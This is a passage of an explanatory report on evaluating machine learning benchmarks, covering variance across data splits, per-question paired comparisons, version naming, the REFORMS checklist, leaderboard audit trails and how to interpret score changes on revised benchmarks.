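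A result from a single split depends partly on chance. According to *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), most deep learning papers measure only the variation from random starting weights, although the choice of training and test data causes much more. The paper recommends using several random splits, varying as many other sources of chance as possible, and accounting for the resulting spread before claiming an improvement. By this standard, even the intervals in the metric learning table are too narrow, because all ten runs used the same test pictures.

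New splits of a revised benchmark must not bring back the shortcut that the revision removed. Shuffling individual scans would again put scans from the same patient in both the training and test sets, so researchers should shuffle patients instead. In the invented hospital, each of the 20 test patients supplies 5% of the test scans, so a few unusual patients could easily change which of two networks scores higher. If the test set has to stay fixed, researchers can resample its questions to estimate the uncertainty.

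### Results for each question

When two models answer the same questions, the uncertainty of the gain depends on how often they disagree. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the newer model gets right, *c* the number that only the older one gets right, and *n* the total. Then

gain = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose the newer model gets 65% of 500 questions right and the older one 60%. If 50 questions are answered correctly only by the newer model and 25 only by the older one, the gain is 5 points with a standard error of 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. A reader who knows only the two totals has to treat them as scores on unrelated tests. The standard error is then 3.1 points, and the gain could plausibly be chance.

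Papers should publish the result for every question so that other researchers can recompute the scores if someone later finds more faulty questions. The makers of a private benchmark can number its questions and publish results by number without revealing the questions.

### Old and new scores side by side

A paper also has to name the exact version of the benchmark. Someone who compared ConvE's Hits@10 of 48.1 on FB15k-237 with TransE's 62.4 on FB15k would conclude that the newer model was much worse, although ConvE beat TransE on both versions. A score reported only as "FrontierMath" is also ambiguous, because that benchmark has had two versions since June 2026. For AI agents, a paper also has to name the scaffold and say whether the agent had internet access.

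Many papers compare two versions of a benchmark using a rank correlation, which can hide the most important change. If ten methods keep their order except that the top two swap places, Spearman's correlation is 0.99, even though the newest method has gone from first to second. The correlation can also be 1 when a method's lead shrinks from 20 points to a fraction of a point. Papers should therefore report the gains alongside the correlation.

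A paper should also report a confidence interval for the correlation, which is usually calculated from few models. The correlation between the full and cleaned versions of TruthfulQA was 0.915 over 14 models. If those models were a random sample of all models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 0.97. A correlation at the lower end would allow the ranking of models to change a good deal.

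### Checklists, arguments and audit trails

Many of these standards appear in *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Authors who fill it in have to identify the exact dataset and code, describe how they chose the models and settings, and justify their baselines. They also have to explain how they dealt with duplicates and related samples, and give uncertainty estimates. The first item is the population the claim is about, which determines whether an overlap between training and test data is a fault.

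Kapoor and colleagues wrote the checklist for scientific papers that use machine learning, such as those on civil war. They exclude papers that develop new methods, though they think parts of the checklist would help there too. No item covers comparing scores on the old and new versions of a benchmark, so authors who claim progress on a revised benchmark would have to add that comparison.

A checklist works only if authors answer it accurately. The 21 questions that Kapoor and Narayanan propose for detecting leaks would have exposed all four faulty papers on civil war. But they admit that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and authors often fail to share these despite promising to. Of 1,792 biomedical papers that offered data on request, 93% had authors who did not provide it. Requiring the material at submission may work better. About half of the papers submitted to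 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included code and data in 2018. After the organisers introduced a checklist the next year, the share rose above 75%, even though sharing remained optional.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step method from psychological testing, in which researchers state the claim, list the conditions that would make it valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. For example, to claim that its model predicts how drugs bind to new proteins better than older models do, a team must test it on proteins that differ from those in the training data and show that its lead holds on other test sets and under other reasonable metrics. If the lead appears on only one revised split, the team can still claim to have the better model on that split. This method won't find bugs in code, but it prevents researchers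 from drawing too broad a conclusion from a correct result.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for coding benchmarks. Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro falls short of this rule. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't rescore their models on the tasks that OpenAI considers sound.

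Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a private coding test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. An audit trail would let outsiders judge whether the test was sound. They would still need both models' results on the cleaner part of the test to know how much of the 4.6-point gain was real. The rule also does not cover how much effort went into setting up each model.

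### One failed test

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a low score on a revised benchmark as proof that models lack an ability. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gives the example of a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the paragraphs in SQuAD, which misled the models but not people. ReasoNet, the best model they tested, fell from 81 to 39. In 2019, a newer model called XLNet-Base scored 89 on the original test and 69 on the altered one. It led ReasoNet by 8 points on the first and 30 on the second, so the revision made the progress look larger. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

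Studies of a model's weaknesses often come out long after the model. In a random sample of ten such papers from a 2021 conference, Bowman found none that analysed a model released after the summer of 2019. Five covered only BERT, a model from 2018. BERT does slightly worse than chance on one test of common-sense reasoning, but DeBERTa, a later model that researchers can use in nearly the same way, gets 96%. A paper on a revised benchmark should therefore test recent models as well as those that were well known when the shortcut was discovered.

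The way researchers select items can also guarantee failure. If a test consists only of questions that one model got wrong, that model scores zero, and similar models will do badly whatever their ability. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such a test are meaningless as a measure of what models can do, and treats the comparison of methods as a separate question. The warning also applies to revisions that keep only items a group of models failed, as the filter for composed image retrieval did when it removed every query that a model could solve with one input.

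Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the current best, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. This is partly meant to protect researchers' credibility. A company that sees a system work well every day has little reason to trust people who call it incapable, and may then also ignore their accurate warnings about its biases.

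### Four outcomes and what they support

The table applies only if researchers ran older and newer methods on both versions of the benchmark, tuned them equally and reported uncertainty intervals. If the drops are equal in points but not in errors, the paper should give both, since the choice of scale can change which row a result belongs in.

| Outcome | Level | Gain and its cause | Control still needed |
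|---|---|---|---|
| Every score falls by about the same number of points | The old scores were too high, unless the revision made the test harder | The newer methods' lead holds and does not depend on this shortcut. It may depend on another one | A method that cannot use the shortcut, to check whether the test became harder, and a test without the input that the claimed ability requires |
| Newer methods fall further | The old scores were too high, especially for newer methods, unless the test became harder | The old lead was too large. Newer methods probably used the shortcut better, but they may have suffered more from a smaller training set or harder items | Matched random removal, and a version of the newer method without access to the shortcut |
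| Older methods fall further | The old scores were too high, especially for older methods, unless the test became harder | The old lead was too small. Older methods may have relied more on the shortcut, or newer ones may cope better with hard items or have trained on the revised test | A search for the revised items in the newer models' training data, and the gain in errors as well as points |
| No score falls | There is no sign that the old scores were too high | The old lead stands. The methods may not have used the shortcut, or the revision may have left it in place or made the test easier in other ways | A shortcut-only baseline on the revised version, and intervals narrow enough to rule out a drop that matters |
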